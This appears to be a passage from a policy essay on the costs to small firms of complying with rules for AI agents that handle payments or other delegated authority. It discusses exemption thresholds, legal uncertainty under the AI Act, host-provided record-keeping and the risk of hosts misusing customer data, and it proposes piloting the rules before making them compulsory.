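Many compliance costs barely depend on how much business a firm does. Suppose keeping records, testing limits and dealing with inspectors costs €20,000 a year. A firm with 1,000 covered handovers a year pays €20 for each, while a firm with 10 million pays a fifth of a cent. The larger firm could therefore charge less even if its agent were worse.

If small firms were exempt, thieves could pass a large payment through one. Gardhouse and colleagues raise a related concern that the California and New York laws, which focus on large developers, may miss capable agents from smaller companies. It makes more sense to exempt small amounts of authority, whatever the size of the firm.

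Legal uncertainty is also expensive. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study in which experts couldn't conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI under the AI Act's risk categories. A large company can pay lawyers to argue about such cases, but a small one may give up on the product. A short list of covered actions would be much easier to follow than these risk categories.

Cloud hosts and agent platforms could keep the records and enforce the limits for their small customers, much as stock exchanges offer tools to brokers. This is probably the cheapest way to bring small firms under the rules, but the host would learn who its customers' suppliers are and what they charge. If it also sold a purchasing agent, it could use that information against its customers. The law should ban hosts from using the records for their own business and let customers move their records to a competing host.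 The US database of share orders cost several times its forecast, so a government should also try the rules on a few dozen small firms and measure their costs before making the duties compulsory.
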